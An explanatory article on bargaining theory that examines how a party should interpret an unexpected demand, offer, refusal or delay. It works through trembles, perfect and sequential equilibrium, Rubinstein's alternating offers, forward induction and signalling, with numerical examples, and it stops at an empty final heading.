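# Interpreting unexpected moves in bargaining: commitment, signal or mistake

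## What an unexpected offer or rejection could mean

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide something of value when none of them gets a share until they agree. A typical model specifies who can make offers and when, what each party gains from each deal, and what happens if the talks fail. Theorists then look for an equilibrium, which is a plan for each party such that nobody gains by departing from their own plan while the others keep to theirs. Each side can then work out what the other will offer, accept and refuse. Real bargainers sometimes make a move that has zero probability under these plans, called an off-equilibrium move. Whoever faces one has to judge why it happened before deciding how to respond.

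Suppose a machine is worth 200 to its seller and 300 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have a surplus of 100 to divide. Both expect to settle at 250, an equal split. Then the seller asks for 270, which would give her 70 of the 100 and leave the buyer 30. He can think of at least six explanations:

- She is committed. She has bound herself not to take less than 70 and will walk away first.
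- She is bluffing. She could come down, and asks for 70 because a committed seller would.
- She has private information. If the machine is really worth 240 to her, the true surplus is only 60, and 270 is the equal split.
- She made a slip, a real mistake such as typing 270 for 250.
- She asked for 250 and the buyer misheard.
- She expects a different equilibrium. Perhaps sellers in her trade usually take 70 and buyers usually agree, and she has no idea that the figure looks odd.

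The buyer's best response depends on which explanation is true. If the seller is committed, he should take the 30, because otherwise he gets nothing. If she is bluffing, he should hold out, and if she misspoke or he misheard, he only needs to ask her to repeat the price. Economists have mostly studied private information. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) use it in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* to explain why strikes and long lawsuits happen. A footnote lists uncertain commitments and multiple equilibria as rival explanations, but not mistakes.

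### Where the expected split comes from

The simplest bargaining model is the ultimatum game. One player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the proposal is rejected, both get nothing. Suppose a seller proposes how to divide 100, and the buyer plans to refuse any share below 50. The seller then does best by demanding 50, and the buyer loses nothing by keeping to his plan. The two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own plan. The same reasoning applies if the buyer insists on 70, or on any other share.

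These equilibria depend on a threat the buyer would not want to carry out. If the seller did demand 70, the buyer would lose 30 by refusing. Subgame perfection is the stricter requirement that each player's plan be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points the plans never reach. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, work through a version in which the players share two indivisible objects. It has nine Nash equilibria, of which two are subgame perfect. When the surplus is finely divisible, subgame perfection implies that the buyer accepts any positive amount, however small, and the seller demands almost everything, which is far more than 70.

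An expectation near 50 needs a different procedure. In the alternating-offers game of *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), a player who rejects a proposal makes the next one, and the rounds can continue forever. A share that arrives one round later is worth only d times as much today, with d between 0 and 1. *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* (Battigalli, 2023) approaches the infinite game through the ultimatum game and a two-round version. With two rounds, the second proposer would take everything in the last round, so the first proposer has to offer d and keeps 1 − d. A third round gives the advantage back to the first proposer. For d = 0.9, the first proposer's share of 100 is 100, 10, 91, 18 and 84 in games of one to five rounds, and it approaches 52.6 as more rounds are added.

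With no last round, the same reasoning fits in one line. Let v be the share that a proposer gets. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets v a round later, which is worth dv now. The proposer must therefore offer dv and keeps 1 − dv. Setting v = 1 − dv gives

v = 1/(1 + d).

To show that this solution is the only one, Osborne and Rubinstein bound the proposer's share from both sides. M is the largest share that any subgame perfect equilibrium gives a proposer, and m is the smallest. A responder can always secure at least dm by waiting, so M is at most 1 − dm. A responder can never get more than dM by waiting, so m is at least 1 − dM. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives M ≤ 1/(1 + d), and substituting the first into the second gives m ≥ 1/(1 + d). Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + d).

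If each side loses 1 percent per round (d = 0.99), the first proposer gets 50.25 of the 100. A buyer who hears a demand for 70 refuses, because accepting would leave him 30, while making his own proposal next round would get him 50.25, worth about 49.75 today.

The unique division survives some changes in the assumptions. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, proves that a weak form of present bias, an extra weight on getting things now, is enough to guarantee it. Other changes shift the division greatly or make it no longer unique. If one player makes all the offers, that player takes everything, and if both propose at the same time in each round, every efficient division is a subgame perfect outcome. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that the one-shot game with simultaneous demands has equilibria at 50–50, 70–30, 80–20 and everywhere in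 between. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, keep the alternating offers but let the players' payoffs during disagreement depend on a further game between them, which can produce multiple equilibria. So a seller who expects 70 is not necessarily confused and may only have a slightly different procedure in mind.

The seller may also be slightly more patient than the buyer thinks. If the seller's discount factor is s and the buyer's is b, a seller who proposes first gets a share of (1 − b)/(1 − sb) in equilibrium. If delay costs the buyer 1 percent per round and the seller 0.43 percent, her share is about 70 percent. A difference in patience too small for an outsider to notice can therefore explain the surprising demand.

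### What the buyer may conclude

Under subgame perfection, oddly, a surprising move does not change what the rival expects the player to do next. The buyer in the alternating-offers game refuses 70 because he is sure that the seller will behave normally from the next round on, and he is still sure after she has demanded 70 ten times in a row. Osborne and Rubinstein object with an example in which a player makes a move that no expectation about the rival could justify. They argue that the rival must then give up at least one of three beliefs that subgame perfection requires him to keep: that the player is rational, that both see the same game, or that the player does not make mistakes.

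A model that lets the buyer change his mind must include something he is unsure about. Theorists use types, which are a player's private characteristics, such as how much the machine is worth to her, how patient she is, or whether she is stubborn and will never lower her demand. The buyer sees the price but not the type. An information set is a group of points in the game that he cannot tell apart when he has to move. The equilibrium path consists of the points that play reaches with positive probability when everyone follows their plans.

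A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is then a set of plans together with a belief for each information set. Each plan must be a best reply from every information set onwards, given the beliefs there, and the beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, had made beliefs part of the equilibrium in this way, including beliefs at information sets that the plans never reach.

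The trouble is in the words "wherever the rule applies". Say the seller's value is either 200 or 240. After a demand for 270, Bayes' rule gives

P(240 | asks 270) = P(asks 270 | 240) × P(240) / P(asks 270).

If both types ask for 250 in equilibrium, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the fraction is undefined and any belief is compatible with the rule.

Such beliefs determine which equilibria exist. Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a 20 percent probability that the seller's value is 240 rather than 200, and the seller can ask for either 250 or 270. If he refuses 270, the only price left is 250, and the extra round costs the seller 15. A seller with a value of 200 would continue and gain 35, while a seller with a value of 240 would lose 5 by continuing, so she leaves. Let p be the probability the buyer assigns to 240 after hearing 270. He gains 30 if he accepts. If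 he refuses, he gains 50 with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing, so he refuses when p is below 40 percent.

The equilibrium in which everyone asks for 250 holds if p is below 40 percent, because neither type then gains by asking for 270. Above 40 percent, the buyer gives in, so both types gain 20 by asking for 270 and the equilibrium fails. The buyer's initial estimate of 20 percent does not determine p, because Bayes' rule does not require him to keep that estimate after an event he thought impossible.

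Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, describes a market-entry game with the same structure. An established firm does not know whether a newcomer is strong or weak, each with probability one half. Sharing the market is worth 50 to the firm, and a price war is worth 60 against a weak newcomer and 0 against a strong one. If the firm believes an unexpected entrant is weak with probability 90 percent, a war is worth 54, so it would fight, and newcomers stay out. If it keeps the probability at one half, a war is worth only 30, so it would share the market, and newcomers enter. Rasmusen calls the first equilibrium implausible, because there is no obvious reason for weak newcomers to enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, but it still satisfies the definition.

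Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied alternating offers when one player does not know which of two types the other is, and got a typically unique prediction only within a particular class of equilibria. Bikhchandani (1992), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information*, revisited that model and observed that "optimistic conjectures" by the uninformed player support most of the equilibria in models of this kind. A buyer with such conjectures takes any unexpected move as proof that the seller is the type he would most like to face. The seller foresees this and never makes an unexpected move, so the buyer's conjectures are never tested.

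Theorists have tried to narrow the choice of beliefs, for instance by assuming that every move has a tiny probability of happening by mistake, so that Bayes' rule never requires dividing by zero. This doesn't always rule beliefs out, since Osborne and Rubinstein give a small game in which every belief from 0 to 1 passes Kreps and Wilson's consistency test, which uses this assumption. Applied work is often even less strict. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, finds that many papers use Bayes' rule "where it applies" without making clear what that means, and shows that the weakest reading lets a player draw absurd conclusions. Under that reading, the buyer could infer from an odd price that the machine has a hidden fault, even though the seller has never looked inside it.

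### Tough demands, generous offers and refusals

The six explanations do not fit every surprise equally well. Any of them could explain a demand that is too tough. Such a demand is hard to interpret because the seller profits if the buyer believes the explanations that flatter the seller. Ausubel and colleagues stress that bargainers have good reason to misrepresent what they know.

If the seller instead asks for 230, which leaves the buyer 70, she is neither bluffing toughness nor committed to a high price. She is much more likely to have made a slip or to be in a hurry, perhaps because she needs the money this week. She may also know something bad about the machine. Ausubel and colleagues discuss a case, which goes back to the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars, where only the seller knows the quality. Suppose her value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer's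 is always one and a half times hers. Only sellers with values below 60 accept a price of 60. Their average value is 30, so the buyer gets something worth 45 to him on average. He also loses on average at every other price, so no trade takes place although both would gain from it. Asking "did you mean that?" helps a buyer who hears 270, but a buyer who hears 230 may lose the bargain by asking.

Suppose the buyer offers 250 and the seller refuses. In an ultimatum game, her refusal cannot be a bluff, because there is no later round in which she could benefit from it. Either she will not accept those terms, because she is committed to refusing them, values the item at more than 250 or considers the offer unfair, or something went wrong. When more rounds follow, a refusal can also be a signal, and it is more credible than a demand alone because the delay hurts her too.

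Some refusals are surprising only because the theory left out an ordinary motive. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, reports that a simple model of step-by-step adjustment predicted fairly well the direction in which opening proposals would move. The model got the size of the movements right only after the experimenters added a bias toward refusing inequitable offers.

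A bare refusal also contains no number, so the buyer learns little until he hears the counteroffer. The rules of the alternating-offers game allow the seller to turn down 250 and then propose 240. A seller who does that is more likely to have made a slip or misheard the offer than to have been holding out for more.

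## Reading the surprise as a mistake

Game theorists have built a theory in which every off-equilibrium move is a mistake, even a demand for 70 that a bargainer repeats round after round. They needed to work out what players should do and believe after a move with probability zero. They assumed rare mistakes because this was a simple way to give every move a positive probability, not because they thought bargainers were clumsy.

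### Selten's trembles

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, wanted to exclude plans that count as equilibria only because nobody ever has to carry them out. Players who never err never reach some parts of a game, so a plan can prescribe foolish behaviour there without hurting the player who adopts it. Selten therefore studied players who do err, and then made their errors increasingly rare.

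The procedure starts by adding mistakes to the game. At each decision, the player has a small probability e of what Selten called "momentary insanity". Some unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the move, and every available move has a positive chance. If a player intends a move with probability s and the mechanism picks it with probability q, the move occurs with probability

(1 − e)s + eq.

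The next step is to find the equilibria of this altered game, in which all players choose their best replies knowing that anybody may err. Finally, every e shrinks towards zero, and the plans that these equilibria approach are called perfect equilibria. A tremble is a mistake whose probability vanishes in this way, unlike that of a slip. Selten proved that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one perfect equilibrium, and that every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect.

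In the ultimatum game, suppose the seller can demand either 50 or 70 out of 100, and the buyer plans to refuse 70. If the seller never demands 70, he loses nothing by this plan. If she demands it by mistake once in a thousand games, he loses 30 in that game, or 0.03 per game on average. He gains nothing in return, so accepting 70 is strictly better however rare the mistake is, and the threat to refuse disappears.

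Selten also assumed that trembles are independent, so a mistake at one decision does not make a mistake at the next more likely. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, explains that each of a player's decisions can be treated as if a different agent made it. The agents all want the same thing but do not control each other, so an error by one is no reason to distrust the next.

### From trembles to beliefs

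Kreps and Wilson used the same device to fill in beliefs. They gave every move a positive probability, so that Bayes' rule applied everywhere, and worked out what each player would believe. They then let the trembles shrink to zero and kept the limiting beliefs. A sequential equilibrium consists of plans and beliefs obtained this way, with each plan a best reply given the beliefs. Perfect equilibrium is slightly stricter, because the plans must be best replies even while the trembles are positive. Van Damme (2002) reports in *Strategic equilibrium* that the two concepts give the same outcomes in almost all games, so the difference rarely matters.

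In the example of the machine, the buyer thought there was a 20 percent chance that it was worth 240 to the seller rather than 200. Both types planned to ask for 250, and he would refuse 270 as long as he gave the higher value a probability p below 40 percent. Let the two types ask for 270 by mistake with probabilities e240 and e200. Bayes' rule now gives

p = 0.2 × e240 / (0.2 × e240 + 0.8 × e200).

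If both types err equally often, p stays at 20 percent and the buyer refuses, but if the 240 type errs three times as often as the other, p rises to 43 percent and he accepts. Shrinking both error probabilities by the same factor leaves p unchanged, because p depends only on their ratio. Selten's definition requires only that an equilibrium be supported by some sequence of trembles whose probabilities approach zero, so the equilibrium at 250 satisfies it.

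Proper equilibrium, from Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, is based on the idea that people try harder to avoid mistakes that hurt them more. If one mistake would lower a player's payoff more than another, the worse mistake is at most a tiny fraction as likely, and this fraction shrinks to zero as mistakes become rarer.

This condition can reverse the conclusion in the machine example. Treat the seller as one player who makes a complete plan before she learns her value, and suppose that the buyer refuses 270. If she plans to ask for 270 only when her value is 240, she loses 10 when she has that value, or 2 on average. If she plans to ask for it only when her value is 200, she loses 15 when she has that value, or 12 on average. The first mistake loses her less on average, so it is far more likely. A buyer who hears 270 should therefore be almost certain that her value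 is 240, and he should accept. The equilibrium at 250 then fails. But if the two types count as separate players, Myerson's condition does not compare their mistakes, and the equilibrium stands.

It is also unclear why costly errors should be so much rarer than minor ones. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson's thought experiment does not justify this assumption. A misplaced decimal point is easy to type but can cost far more than a slightly careless offer.

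### A refusal in Rubinstein's game

Suppose d = 0.9 and the seller proposes the equilibrium division, keeping 52.6 and offering the buyer 47.4. The buyer refuses, even though he can do no better by waiting, since 52.6 a round later is worth 47.4 now. If the seller treats the refusal as a tremble, she considers it an isolated error and expects him to propose 52.6 for himself in the next round. He demands 70 instead. She refuses, because accepting would give her 30 and waiting is worth 47.4. She then offers him 47.4 percent of what is left, as confident that he will accept as she was at the start.

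After ten such rounds, the buyer has refused 47.4 percent five times and demanded 70 percent five times. The surplus has shrunk to 34.9, so 47.4 percent of it is now worth 16.5. The prediction for round eleven is still that she offers 47.4 percent and he accepts.

Selten defined perfection for finite games, but Rubinstein's game has no last round. *On Rationalizability in Two-Person Alternating-Offer Bargaining* (Vannetelbosch, 1996) applied trembles to Rubinstein's game without assuming equilibrium. It started from rationalizability, which requires each player's plan to be a best reply to some belief about the other's plan, which must itself be a best reply to some belief, and so on. These beliefs need not be correct, so each side may keep expecting the other to give way, which allows delay and even perpetual disagreement. Adding trembles left only the subgame perfect division.

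If both players expect sensible behaviour after every possible offer, a responder accepts any share above 90, because even the whole surplus next round is worth only 90 now. A proposer can therefore secure at least 10. Since the responder proposes next round, waiting is worth at least 9 to them now, so no proposer gets more than 91. Repeating the argument narrows the proposer's share to between 18.1 and 83.7, and further repetitions converge on 52.6.

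Every pass requires another layer of confidence in the other side's reasoning. In *Two-Person Sequential Bargaining with Boundedly Rational Players* (1995), Vannetelbosch stopped the process after a limited number of steps. This still ruled out perpetual disagreement but allowed delay, and the outcomes fitted experimental results better than the subgame perfect equilibrium did. A buyer who refuses 47.4 may therefore be perfectly rational but expect something different from the seller.

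### Ten slips in a row

The seller's confidence in round eleven is hard to defend. Suppose the buyer slips 1 percent of the time, independently in each round. The probability of ten slips in ten rounds is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^−20. Now suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance from the start that he was a stubborn type, who always demands 70 and refuses anything less. A stubborn buyer makes all ten of these moves with certainty. The odds of stubbornness against slips are then

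10^−6 / 10^−20 = 10^14 to 1.

She could have suspected stubbornness well before the tenth round, because each surprising move multiplies the odds of stubbornness over error by 100. The odds are even after three moves and 100 to 1 after four. The rarer his errors, the weaker the mistake explanation becomes. If he errs only once in a billion decisions, a single surprising move already makes stubbornness a thousand times more likely than error.

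The theory avoids this conclusion only because Rubinstein's game contains no stubborn types. Their prior probability is zero, so no evidence can raise it, and trembles are the only explanation left. Van Damme warns that possibilities that seem negligible beforehand can have large effects once something unexpected happens, and that even vanishingly small uncertainty about payoffs can change which equilibria make sense.

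The calculation also depends heavily on the slips being independent. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the buyer misread his instructions and thinks he must get 70. That misunderstanding would produce all ten moves, and it is a thousand times more likely than stubbornness, which has a one-in-a-million chance. Repetition is therefore evidence against a series of unrelated slips, but not against a single lasting mistake. Dekel, discussing papers by Binmore and van Damme, suspects that nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether a player has unusual payoffs or thinks irrationally. The seller may be able to tell them apart by asking the buyer to check his instructions.

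### The dispute over backward induction

Backward induction solves a game by working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the start. Subgame perfection extends this method to all games. The method assumes that players will behave rationally from any point onwards, whatever they have done before. Van Damme calls this assumption persistent rationality and illustrates the difficulty with it using a small game, a variation on one by Philip Reny.

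One dollar lies on a table, and Ann can take it or leave it. If she leaves it, the sum doubles and Bob can take two dollars. If he leaves them too, Ann can take four dollars for herself or let each of them have three. By backward induction, Ann would take the four, so Bob should take the two, so Ann should take the one. If she leaves it anyway and Bob thinks this was a slip, he takes the two dollars. But if he thinks she is someone who passes up money, and sees at least a two-in-three chance that she will do so again by choosing three dollars each, he does at least as well by leaving the two. Ann can exploit this by leaving the first dollar on purpose and taking four later, which gains her money on average if there is more than a one-in-four chance that Bob will leave the two dollars.

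Reny concludes that the assumption behind backward induction undermines itself. Backward induction requires common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. That common knowledge is no longer possible once a player has made a move that no rational player would make. Ken Binmore's more psychological argument is that human reasoning may fall short of the ideal in systematic ways, so one departure can help to predict the next, and theorists should model how people actually think. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he writes that most now accept that rational players need not return to their backward-induction plans after a deviation.

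Van Damme adds that even a single surprise may be deliberate. Suppose a player can take 2 and leave, or enter a second game that pays her 3 if it ends her way, 1 if it ends the other player's way, and nothing if the two fail to coordinate. In one perfect equilibrium, she takes the 2 because both expect the second game to go the other player's way. If she enters anyway, the other player can treat this as a one-time mistake and still expect her to settle for 1. But it is far more natural to conclude that she gave up a certain 2 because she is aiming for 3. The equilibrium is proper as well as perfect, so Myerson's condition does not rule it out. Van Damme advises allowing for the possibility of a one-time mistake without insisting on it.

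Robert Aumann defended backward induction in 1995 by proving that common knowledge of rationality implies it when players see every earlier move. But this does not really answer Reny. Under Aumann's assumption nobody departs from the plans, so the proof does not help the seller in round eleven, when the assumption has already failed. Dekel holds that, on a suitable definition, common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. He would still use the method cautiously, because many people find it appealing and economists have learned a lot from it about empty threats.

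Another defence is that trembles are a way to test whether a plan is coherent, not a description of how people err. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) support this by deriving perfect and proper equilibrium from players' preferences, without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. Roughly, a player has a main theory of what the other will do and a backup theory that matters only when the main one leaves two options tied. In the ultimatum game, a buyer who is sure he will never hear a demand for 70 should still plan to accept it, in case he does.

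Treating a surprising move as a mistake works well for checking whether a threat is credible. It helps much less once such a move has occurred, because the seller then needs to know how likely each explanation is. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* makes a similar distinction, noting that attributing deviations to trembles is logically consistent but may not be empirically plausible.

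### Beliefs that trembles leave open

Someone who treats every surprise as a tremble must still form beliefs about which tremble occurred. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) objects that theorists can choose these beliefs almost as freely as they choose strategies, without having to justify them in the same way. He proposes the agnostic sequential equilibrium, which must remain a sequential equilibrium under every belief that some vanishing trembles could produce.

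One of Milchtaich's examples is a sale of information. A dollar bill is in either a blue or a yellow box, with equal probability. The seller knows which, but only the buyer can open a box, and he can open only one. By guessing he would get 50 cents on average, so he should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for the answer. Yet in one perfect Bayesian equilibrium the seller gets only 10 cents. The buyer plans to pay 10 cents and to treat any other price as proof that the bill is in the blue box. If she asks for 30 cents, he opens the blue box without paying. Similar beliefs can support any price from 0 to 50 cents. But the buyer has no reason to think that 30 cents means blue rather than yellow, and if the bill is in the yellow box, he would do better to pay than to open the blue one. Under Milchtaich's approach, the seller therefore gets exactly 50 cents.

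The equilibrium at 250 in the machine example fails the same test. After a demand for 270, the buyer should refuse if he thinks the seller's value is 200 and accept if he thinks it is 240, and trembles can produce either belief. Another equilibrium survives, in which the 240 type always asks for 270, the 200 type asks for 270 with probability 3/8 and for 250 otherwise, and the buyer accepts 270 with probability 3/7. After hearing 270, the buyer puts a 40 percent probability on the higher value, which leaves him indifferent between accepting and refusing. Both prices occur regularly, so neither is a surprise and the buyer's belief follows from Bayes' rule.

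The test's drawback is that some games have no agnostic equilibrium. For these, Milchtaich predicts a set of strategies and leaves some reactions open, as he does for unexpected prices in the information sale. He also accepts that the players' interests may justify ruling out some beliefs, for example by the intuitive criterion, and that more equilibria then pass the test. But his agnosticism covers only the past. After a surprise, everyone still expects the original plans to be followed from then on. In Rubinstein's game, both sides see every move, so there are no beliefs about the past to vary, and the test leaves the seller's confidence in round eleven unchanged.

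Sometimes the uncertain belief is about timing, as in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025), where the responder forgets earlier offers and does not know which round it is. This might describe a prosecutor's office that sends a different attorney to each stage of plea bargaining. The proposer makes all the offers, and each must be either greedy (75 to 25) or fair (50 to 50). If they reach no deal by the deadline, both get nothing. A responder with a normal memory would accept 25 in the last round, so the proposer would make the greedy offer at once and the responder would accept it.

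With a forgetful responder, there is also an equilibrium in which the proposer always makes the fair offer. This equilibrium depends on what the responder would believe after an unexpected greedy offer. He refuses and waits for 50 if he thinks it is the first round, but should take the 25 if he thinks it is the last. With two rounds, and if delay doesn't reduce payoffs, he refuses whenever he considers the first round more likely than the last. The proposer expects a refusal and stays with the fair offer.

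Trembles give this belief some support. A greedy offer requires one mistake in the first round but two in the second. The game reaches the second round if either the responder refuses an offer of 50 by mistake, or the proposer makes a greedy first offer by mistake and the responder refuses it as planned. The proposer must then make a greedy offer by mistake in the second round. If all these mistakes are equally rare, the greedy offer is much more likely to have come in the first round. But the definition does not require them to be equally rare. If a greedy first offer is even less likely than a mistaken refusal of 50 followed by a mistaken greedy offer, the greedy offer probably came in the last round and the responder should accept it.

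Wittbrodt also finds an equilibrium in which the responder refuses a third of greedy offers on purpose rather than by mistake, hoping that a fair one will follow. With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer makes the greedy offer first and repeats it 53 percent of the time after a refusal, and about 6 percent of negotiations end without a deal. The responder's advantage depends on the proposer having only a few offers to choose from. He gets nothing if she can name any division, delay makes a deal worth less, and her later offers do not depend on the ones he refused, because she can then always offer slightly less than he expects to receive by waiting.

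## Reading the surprise as a signal of private information

If a seller deliberately asks for 270 when the buyer expected 250, the buyer can learn something about her by asking what kind of seller would gain from that demand. Theorists call this reasoning forward induction. It uses a player's past moves to predict the next ones, whereas backward induction ignores them.

### Ruling out types

The best-known version is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps introduced in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). It tests an equilibrium in three steps:

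1. Pick a move that no type makes in the equilibrium.
2. For each type, find the best result the move could bring if the other side responds sensibly to some belief. Eliminate the type if even this is worse than its equilibrium payoff.
3. Let the other side consider only the remaining types. If one of them would then gain from the move, whatever the other side believes about which of them it faces, the equilibrium fails.

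Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, describes an imaginary speech behind the criterion. In it, the player asks the other side to believe that she is one of the remaining types, because otherwise she would have no reason to make the move or the speech.

In the example, the machine is worth either 200 or 240 to the seller, and both types of seller plan to ask for 250. If the buyer accepted 270, either type would gain 20, so the criterion rules out neither type, and the equilibrium passes the test.

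The result changes if the seller has to take the machine off the market for a month before asking for 270. Say this costs her 25 if her value is 200 but only 5 if it is 240, because she then has more use for the machine. By withdrawing it, a seller with a value of 200 could get at most 45, which is less than the 50 she gets by asking for 250 at once. A seller with a value of 240 could get 25 instead of 10. A buyer who sees the machine withdrawn should therefore conclude that the seller's value is 240 and accept 270, so the equilibrium fails.

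Banks and Sobel (1987) developed a stricter approach. The version known as D1 can rule out a type even if it might gain from the move. It does so when some other type would strictly prefer to make the move under every response that would leave the first type willing to make it.

Go back to the demand for 270 without the month's wait, and let a be the probability that the buyer accepts. If he refuses, a seller with a value of 200 ends up with 35 and a seller with a value of 240 leaves with nothing. The lower type gains from asking for 270 if

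70a + 35(1 − a) > 50,

which means that a must exceed 3/7, or about 43 percent. The higher type gains if 30a > 10, so a only has to exceed 33 percent. Any chance of acceptance that tempts the lower type also tempts the higher one, and D1 therefore eliminates the lower type. The buyer should accept 270, and the equilibrium at 250 fails. Banks and Sobel also defined a weaker condition, called divinity. Under it, the buyer only has to avoid thinking the higher value less likely than before, so he can stay near his initial estimate of 20 percent and keep refusing.

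Relying on D1 is risky for the buyer here. Once he accepts 270, both types gain 20 by asking for it, so he can no longer infer anything about her value from the demand. Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, avoid this problem with a stricter test. They look for a group of types who gain from a surprising move whatever the other side believes about which of them it faces, while types outside the group do not. The bare demand for 270 fails this test, because a seller with a value of 200 also gains when the buyer believes that her value is 240. The demand after a month's withdrawal passes. In one broad class of signalling games, Eső and Schummer find that only one outcome is safe from such moves, and D1 selects the same one. That is a good argument for D1 in those games, but not for applying it to every odd price.

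### If every surprise counts as weakness

Rubinstein (1985), in *Choice of conjectures in a bargaining game with incomplete information*, showed that the outcome of bargaining depends on how players draw inferences from unexpected moves, as well as on the procedure and their patience.

In a simple version of his model, each round of delay costs a fixed amount. Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing 100, and each round costs her 2. It costs him 6 if he is weak and 1 if he is strong, and only he knows which. If she makes the first proposal, she gets everything when she knows he is weak and 1 when she knows he is strong. But she is unsure, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that he is weak.

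Now suppose she treats any unexpected counteroffer as proof of weakness. She demands 80. If the buyer refuses and counters, she expects to get all 100 in the next round, so she turns down anything below 98. A strong buyer who offers her 98 keeps 2, loses 1 to the delay and ends up with 1. Both he and a weak buyer do better by accepting 20 straight away. The same reasoning can support any demand from 2 to 99.

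Reading a surprise as a signal can also support a long stalemate. Both sides may demand everything for ten rounds and then settle on 25 for the seller, which leaves her 5 after the costs of delay. If she tried to settle at the start, play would switch to an equilibrium that gives her only 2. If the buyer tried, she would infer that he is weak and demand almost everything. So each side waits, although neither learns anything from the ten rounds.

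Rubinstein narrowed the possibilities by having the seller ask which type of buyer would benefit from the counteroffer. Suppose the buyer refuses her demand for 80 and offers her 77. He saves 3, which is worth a round's delay if the delay costs him 1 but not if it costs him 6, so she must conclude that he is strong. If he offers her 70, both types would benefit, and she must not become more confident that he is strong. With these restrictions, the outcome depends on her initial estimate:

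| Chance that the buyer is weak | If he is weak | If he is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5% | Seller gets 1 at once | Seller gets 1 at once |
| 37.5% to 50% | Seller gets 6 at once | Seller gets 0 a round later |
| Above 50% | Seller gets 100 at once | Seller gets 94 a round later |

When her estimate is 25 percent, the prediction is a single outcome instead of a range from 2 to 99. But if her estimate rises from just below 50 percent to just above it, nearly the whole surplus moves from the buyer to the seller. The shift is so large partly because the fixed costs are an extreme assumption, under which the side with the higher cost gets almost nothing. Bikhchandani later ruled out the optimistic conjectures differently, by limiting how beliefs may change after an unexpected offer.

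### Waiting as a signal

A buyer can also try to signal a strong position by delaying his reply. Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, studied a model in which players choose how long to wait before making an offer.

Suppose the item costs the seller nothing, and the buyer values it at either 100 or 60. If she knew his value and both were patient, they would split the surplus about equally, at a price of 50 or 30. A buyer with a value of 100 would naturally like to pass for one with a value of 60. He gains 50 by trading now at 50. If he waits and then pays 30, he gains 70, but the delay shrinks this to 70d, where d is the fraction of the deal's value that remains. He has no reason to imitate the other type if

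70d ≤ 50,

so d must be at most 5/7. If the deal loses 1 percent of its value per day, this takes about 34 days. A buyer with a value of 60 is willing to wait that long. He then gains 30 × 5/7, or about 21.4, whereas paying 50 at once would leave him only 10.

Delay works as a signal because bargainers who expect to gain more lose more by waiting. On the first day of delay, a buyer hoping to gain 70 loses 0.70, and one hoping to gain 30 loses 0.30. Cramton (1992) adds in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* that delay is a better signal than price, because a strong bargainer's price is easier to imitate than their patience. But when the buyer's value is 60, the wait destroys about 17 of the 60 that the two could have shared.

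Allowing faster replies does not shorten the 34-day delay, which depends on how quickly the deal loses value. Admati and Perry find that the delay remains even when the minimum time between offers becomes tiny. Cramton contrasts this with models in which players cannot postpone their offers. In a large class of equilibria in those models, delay disappears as the rounds get shorter.

In Cramton's own model, neither side knows the other's value. Both start by waiting, and each becomes more pessimistic as time passes, because a trader who expected a large gain would already have made an offer. Eventually one of them makes an offer, or they give up. If a deal is possible, they reach it after at most two offers. Cramton stresses that this is just one of a continuum of equilibria.

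An accidental delay can look exactly like a deliberate one. Suppose a buyer with a value of 100 writes to accept a price of 50, but the message never arrives and he notices only after 34 days. By then the seller has concluded that his value is 60 and will sell for 30. He has no reason to correct her, because he would then have to pay 20 more. The mistake leaves him about as well off as if he had paid 50 on the first day, but the seller loses more than half of what she would have received. Shorter accidental delays also matter when the buyer's value can lie anywhere in a range, as in Cramton's model, because the seller lowers her estimate a little with every day of silence.

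Delay seems to affect real bargaining. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong used millions of eBay negotiations to estimate its causal effect. Sellers were more likely to accept a buyer's offer the longer the buyer took, but negotiations were more likely to fail the longer the seller took. A longer delay by either side also made the other less likely to counteroffer. Fong considers the results consistent with delay as a signal of bargaining power. The effects appeared even for delays under six hours and for cheap goods. Many delays that short must have ordinary causes, such as sleep or work, so people may often be reading a signal into silence that wasn't meant as one.

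Delay is a less effective way for a buyer to signal a low value if the seller can sell elsewhere. Suppose she could sell the item elsewhere for 25 at once. She would not wait 34 days for a payment of 30, since that is worth only 21.4 to her now. Wickelgren shows in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* that such an alternative can hurt the seller. It limits how far buyers with low values can use delay to distinguish themselves, and buyers with high values then no longer always accept her offer immediately.

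### Signals about intentions

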